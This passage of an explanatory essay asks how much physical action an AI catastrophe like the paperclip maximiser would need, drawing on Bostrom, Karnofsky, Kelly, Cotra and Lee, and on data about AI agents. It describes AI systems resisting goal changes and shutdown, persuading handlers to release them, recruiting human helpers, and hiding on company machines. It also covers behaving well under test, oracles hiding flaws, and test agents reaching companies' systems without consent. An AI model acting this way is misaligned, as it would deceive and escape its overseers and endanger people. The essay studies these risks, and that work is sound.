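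The swap test would separate these influences by telling Luna to maximise the staff's job satisfaction instead of profit, while keeping the attendance record, the questions and the reviewers the same. If Luna still recommended dismissal, the questions or the attendance record probably mattered more than the objective. If it recommended another warning and Andon Labs accepted that, the objective would have changed whether someone kept their job, even though Luna could not dismiss anyone by itself.

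## The paperclip maximiser: how much action a catastrophe would need

Luna could open a shop because Andon Labs had signed the lease, provided $100,000 and agreed to employ the people Luna chose. The paperclip maximiser would have to get premises, money and labour for itself, and keep getting more until nobody could stop it. No such system exists, so the case for and against this scenario rests mostly on argument, though some data now exist on what AI agents can do.

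### Bostrom's thought experiment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect far better than the best human minds in almost every field, including social skills. He writes that it need not have human motives and that its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible. He suggests that if well-meaning programmers made a serious mistake in designing its goals, it could turn first the whole earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. These factories are a better guide to what it would need than popular versions of the story, in which it usually turns the world into paperclips.

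Bostrom expects the paperclip maximiser to "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal", because an agent judges every option, including accepting a new goal, by the goal it has now. In the paperclip workshop, the owner's switch to saving wire would eliminate all 80 boxes, a loss by the program's original objective. A program that could foresee and prevent the switch would therefore do better by that objective if it did so. The workshop's planner can't foresee or prevent the switch, but a superintelligence might be able to.

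In *The superintelligent will* (2012), Bostrom defends two more general claims. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same things are useful to all of them. Money and computing power, for example, would help a system make either paperclips or stamps.

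If that is right, the swap test needs a carefully chosen replacement objective. Replacing paperclips with stamps would change what the factories made but not how many people survived their construction, so the difference in survivors would be zero even though each objective would have caused a catastrophe. A more useful replacement would be an objective that leaves people in control, such as filling one order for paperclips and then waiting for instructions.

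Bostrom's 2003 paper doesn't describe how the system gets from the programmers' mistake to the first factory. He argues that a superintelligence would be very powerful because it could plan well and would quickly develop new technology, such as molecular manufacturing and weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. Each of these technologies would require equipment, and the equipment that exists already belongs to someone.

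### Messages, money and people

The simplest way for an AI to act on the world is to send a message. Bostrom, like Sharkey and colleagues, thinks that a system able only to exchange text with its handlers might persuade them to release it, although they are free to refuse. He cites an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called the AI-box experiment, in which one person played the AI and tried to persuade another to release it. This is weak evidence about machines, because both players were human and Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations.

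An AI system has already obtained money by sending messages. According to IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight*, the investor Marc Andreessen asked Truth Terminal, a semi-autonomous agent on the social network X, about its goals and financial needs, then sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. He could have refused, and few people who refused such a request would make the news.

A bank can also refuse to open an account or block a payment. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency removes much of this protection. No central authority controls it, nobody can reverse a recorded payment, accounts don't have to carry their owners' names, and strangers can trade without a trusted intermediary. But sellers can still refuse. A landlord may want a signature on the lease, and a wire merchant may want to know which company is buying.

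A system with money can try to hire people, as Luna did. RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks for people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 listings public on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through software connections and 204 through web browsers. These counts don't show how many listings came from AI agents acting by themselves, because a person can use a software connection and a program can operate a browser.

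The listings received 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing, and the median pay was $25 per worker. But only 37 listings were marked as completed, and 35 of those recorded no filled places, so it is unclear how much work anyone did. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that researchers need to repeat the measurement on other platforms and over a longer period before generalising from it.

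Workers can refuse a task only on the basis of what they know about it. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 posted through software. A listing also describes a single task, not the plan it belongs to, so someone who would refuse to help build a factory on a neighbour's farm might agree to measure the field for $25.

### Materials and factories

The workshop needs 120 kg of wire to make 120 boxes, and a program with money can order it. The program could not buy all the steel in the world, because the price would rise as it bought more, some owners would not sell at any price, and governments could ban further sales. To take the rest, it would need force or control of a government.

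Factories also need people to run and repair them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI might no longer need those people. Cotra defines *self-sufficient AI* as AI systems with enough mines, power plants, chip factories and robots to keep growing in number if every human died. She thinks this will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

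Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra believes companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that poor control software limits them more than poor bodies do. Lee thinks the robots' hands are far less capable than human ones and that the robots break down too often. He points to small delivery robots, which seemed ready for wide use six years earlier and still aren't widespread, even though they needed no major breakthrough.

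Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 useful humanoid robots in the first year and double production every year. Their total output will pass 100 million during the fourteenth year. If each robot runs for ten years, nearly all of them will still be working. If each lasts only a week and nobody can repair it, fewer than two million will be working at any time, even though factories make more than 80 million that year. In that case, production figures alone would greatly overstate what the robots could do.

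Production might grow much faster in an emergency. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines superintelligent systems converting all car factories to make robots and creating a robot economy within months. He compares this to the way countries converted factories in wartime. But governments ordered those conversions, so an AI system would need similar authority or the agreement of the companies that own the factories.

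Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this work because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

A smaller workforce might be enough if AI systems directed it. Cotra suggests a few thousand people could fill the gaps left by millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces are scattered around the world and someone has to be there for the 1% of each job that a robot can't do. Lee also hopes people wouldn't accept a life of following instructions through an earpiece.

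As long as the factories need people, killing everyone would reduce the number of paperclips, so a competent maximiser would have a reason to keep its workers alive, even if it treated them badly. Cotra says that AI systems seem to need self-sufficiency to cause full human extinction. Once the maximiser was self-sufficient, it would no longer need people's labour, and they would be using land and energy it could put into paperclips. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people tend to die as a side effect if AI systems that don't care about them use the world's resources for their own ends. A lesser catastrophe, such as a long power cut, would not require a robot workforce.

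### Resisting a shutdown

Anyone able to switch off the servers in a data centre can stop a system that depends on them. The owner could do so, or a court could order it. To prevent this, the system would need hidden servers, people willing to defend its servers, or weapons.

At present, using force also depends on people who can refuse. *Liberty by Design*, an essay on AI and political power, argues that most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under orders, which limits what a commander can do. A fully automated army would remove that limit. The essay is about human commanders, but the same change would help an AI system trying to take control of an army, because it would have to defeat the security of the army's software rather than persuade thousands of soldiers.

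### The case for a small beginning

The argument that an AI system could start with almost nothing has four premises:

1. A highly capable system, or a very large number of systems with human-level skills, can communicate with many people.
2. Some of those people will give it money or work for it because of pay, persuasion or threats.
3. It can use money and helpers to run more copies and buy equipment, and use those to get more money and helpers.
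4. It can continue until people are no longer able to stop it.

The conclusion is that messages alone could be enough to begin a catastrophe. Bostrom's argument relies on the AI having superhuman planning and persuasion. Yudkowsky expects a similar sequence. In the *Transcript* of a question session for the podcast Bankless, he says the easy way for a system on the internet to begin is to get people to do things. He thinks it would then seek faster physical infrastructure of its own, because people are so slow.

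Holden Karnofsky argues that superintelligence isn't necessary. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines an AI system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so its developer could afford a great many copies:

number of copies for a year = computation for training / computation to run one copy for a year

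For example, if training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and one copy of the AI uses 10¹⁴ a second, each copy needs about 3 × 10²¹ a year. The computation used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky, drawing on an earlier report by Cotra, estimates several hundred million copies, or 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers.

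The developer would own the first computers and could decide what the copies did with them. Karnofsky assumes that the copies are hostile and coordinated, because he wants to know whether they could win if they tried. He expects people to create most of the copies willingly because they are profitable. He thinks that if people threatened to shut the copies down, they could recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or hide what they were doing on a company's own machines.

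His argument becomes stronger when the system needs only one willing helper. If each person has a probability p of agreeing and the system asks n people, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 50,000 messages has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. But if one in 1,000 recipients reports the message to the authorities, there will be about 50 reports. Other steps may need several particular people to agree. If a factory needs a landowner, a bank, a power company, a planning authority and a builder, and each agrees half the time, the chance that all five agree is about 3%. The system could try other towns, but each attempt would take time and bring it to more people's attention. The calculation assumes the five decisions are independent, but a bank's approval might persuade the builder.

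The best reply to the small-beginning argument is that recruiting the first helper leads to runaway growth only if the system's resources keep growing as it expands. If they double every month, $1,000 becomes about $1 billion in 20 months. If they shrink by 10% a month, it becomes about $120. The real businesses run by AI agents have mostly lost money so far, so they haven't sustained this growth. In simulation, the best vending agents multiplied their money about 31 times in a year, but they had only one machine and could not keep expanding. Neither result is strong evidence about a far more capable system, but both are reasons to check whether an agent can reinvest its gains, as well as whether it can obtain the first $1,000.

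### The case that thinking is not enough

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, criticises what he calls "thinkism" in The Technium's *Thinkism*. He describes a scenario in which a new superintelligence works out how artificial proteins fold within hours, orders some from laboratories by email, and has the beginnings of advanced nanotechnology two days later. Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work. His argument comes down to three premises:

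1. Solving problems such as ageing or nuclear fusion requires facts that existing data don't contain.
2. Finding those facts requires experiments, prototypes and failures in the physical world.
3. Many of these take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks.

He concludes that not much would happen the day after a superintelligence appeared. He accepts that such a system could be built and would speed up science, but cells would still grow at their own rate and physicists would still need a collider. GPT-5's protein experiments, for example, usually had to run for 20 hours. A simulation can save time, but someone still has to check it against the real system.

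In an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a fast-thinking system would notice this delay and work to reduce it. Their page *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* suggests that the system could look for experiments that give results sooner. It could also take its ten best guesses about an unknown fact, design a device that works whichever of them is true, and skip the test.

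Skipping tests works best when few facts are unknown. Suppose the ten guesses for each unknown include the truth 90% of the time. A device that depends on one unknown then works 90% of the time, but a device that depends on 20 independent unknowns works only about 12% of the time. If the guesses included the truth 99% of the time, the second device would work about 82% of the time. How much experimenting a superintelligence would need therefore depends on how well it can predict things nobody has measured, and there is no direct evidence about that.

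Kelly's argument is also more about speed than safety, since a catastrophe that took ten years would still be a catastrophe. The delay helps only if people notice the danger and can still refuse to supply what the system needs next. Karnofsky expects warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people may stay quiet until they see a chance to win together.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish *capability*, what a system can do, from *power*, its ability to change its environment. They argue that people may be unable to stop capability from growing but can limit how much power they give to AI systems. They also doubt that anyone would put a system as literal-minded as the paperclip maximiser in charge of anything important, since it would already have failed in smaller jobs, for example by emptying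 a company's bank account to buy office paperclips.

This reply works well against a system that misunderstands instructions, but less well against one that understands them and behaves well while people are testing it. Karnofsky's hostile copies do useful work for years, so their owners give them more responsibility. To tell the two kinds of system apart, testers would have to know whether a system would behave the same way with more power, which is hard to find out without giving it more power.

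If one company's AI system began buying up the world's steel, its rivals' systems could help detect it and bid against it. Karnofsky answers that this balance of power won't help if the AI systems share goals that differ from people's and cooperate against them. That is a large assumption, and in the simulated vending competition, agents that agreed on a minimum price soon undercut one another. But copies of one model might cooperate more easily, because they would have the same training and might not be scored separately.

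### Systems that only answer questions

One way to avoid these problems would be to build systems that only give advice. In 2012 Karnofsky proposed distinguishing a *tool AI* from an agent. A tool calculates an answer and shows it to a person, who decides what to do. His example was Google Maps, which displays a route but does not make the user take it.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, can learn more by choosing its own experiments, and can use its computing time better by deciding what to work on next. The cooling projects support the first two points, since Google's operators found the AI's advice too much work to carry out and BCOOLER learned more from its own experiments than from past records.

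This economic pressure depends on the task. A patient deciding whether to have surgery can spend a week considering one recommendation, whereas a cooling plant needs a new setting every few minutes. Tools are therefore likely to remain in use where decisions are rare and important. These include some of the decisions that would matter most to a paperclip maximiser, such as whether to sell it a steelworks. But a company whose competitors have automated those decisions might feel it can't take a week over each one.

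In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examine a stricter form of the idea, an *oracle*, which they define as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They discuss ways to control an oracle and conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. An oracle can affect the world through people who follow its answers. If it designed a factory, it could hide a flaw that the engineers were unable to recognise, and their freedom to refuse the design would then give little protection.

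In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose removing the goal as well as the actions. Their *Scientist AI*, a research plan rather than a finished system, would learn to explain the world instead of learning to achieve results in it. One part would produce theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They want it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and assist research on building smarter systems safely.

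Even an honest forecast can change what it predicts, as with the rent recommendations. Suppose a widely trusted AI predicts that a bank will fail, so depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the AI had predicted that the bank would survive, depositors would have left their money in and the bank would have survived. Either forecast would have been accurate, so training the AI for accuracy doesn't determine which one it gives. An AI with a hidden goal could choose the one that served that goal.

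Bengio and colleagues would have the system forecast what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything. In that world the bank's depositors can't react to the forecast, so the system gains nothing by steering them. But the forecast may be wrong in the real world once somebody publishes it. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a second copy of the system to withhold answers likely to influence the world in unacceptable ways, such as by swaying an election.

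The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was above a limit chosen by people. This would give it the authority to refuse that human handlers have in Bostrom's example. The limit matters a great deal when an agent takes many actions. If the Scientist AI allows a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, they would cause about one serious harm a day on average, even if every estimate is correct. People would have to set a stricter limit or look at the combined risk of many actions. The Scientist AI also wouldn't stop agents whose owners chose not to use it.

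### What AI agents can already do

The idea that AI systems lack the means to act has become easier to test. Stein's count of agent tools, described earlier, began with 73,338 possible packages from GitHub and Smithery, two sites where developers share software. Removing duplicates, documentation and unrelated code left 19,388. A language model then sorted the packages' tools by whether they read, reason or act. Fourteen specialists each checked 100 of the tools and agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

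| | Start of the period | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Packages that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New packages with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Only 36% of the published tools can act, so the high share of downloads reflects what people install more than what developers publish. A general-purpose tool, such as one that controls a web browser, lets an agent do most things a person can do online. It is also harder to regulate than a tool with one function, because the same browser can order office supplies or move a company's savings.

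The number of payment packages grew about 34-fold in 13 months, while the number of tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold. Payments therefore became much more available without clearly becoming a larger part of what agents can do. Payment packages now make up about 8% of all packages, and many of them may have few users.

The download counts cover only 3,854 of the packages and leave out many hosted services. They may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies rely on. Software development and other computing work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of package downloads, and the collection has far more tools for editing files than for running factories. In occupations where mistakes are serious, the tools usually handle parts of the job where mistakes matter less. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

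Anthropic measured how much freedom people gave agents in practice. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions in the simplest tasks to 67% in the most complex.

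The company also studied Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving every step to watching for problems. But people who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

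Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase continued smoothly between releases of new models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, people's caution limited these agents more than the agents' abilities did, and people can become less cautious without any advance in AI. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

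These measurements have large gaps. Claude judged which actions had safeguards or looked irreversible, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data. They saw individual actions, so they could not tell whether a series of harmless steps added up to something dangerous. A customer might have had a person check the result later, or been running a simulation in which no money moved.

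They also describe what agents did in ordinary use, where most had no reason to go beyond their task. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached the systems of real companies without those companies' agreement. Counting the tools and permissions people give an agent can therefore underestimate what it can reach.
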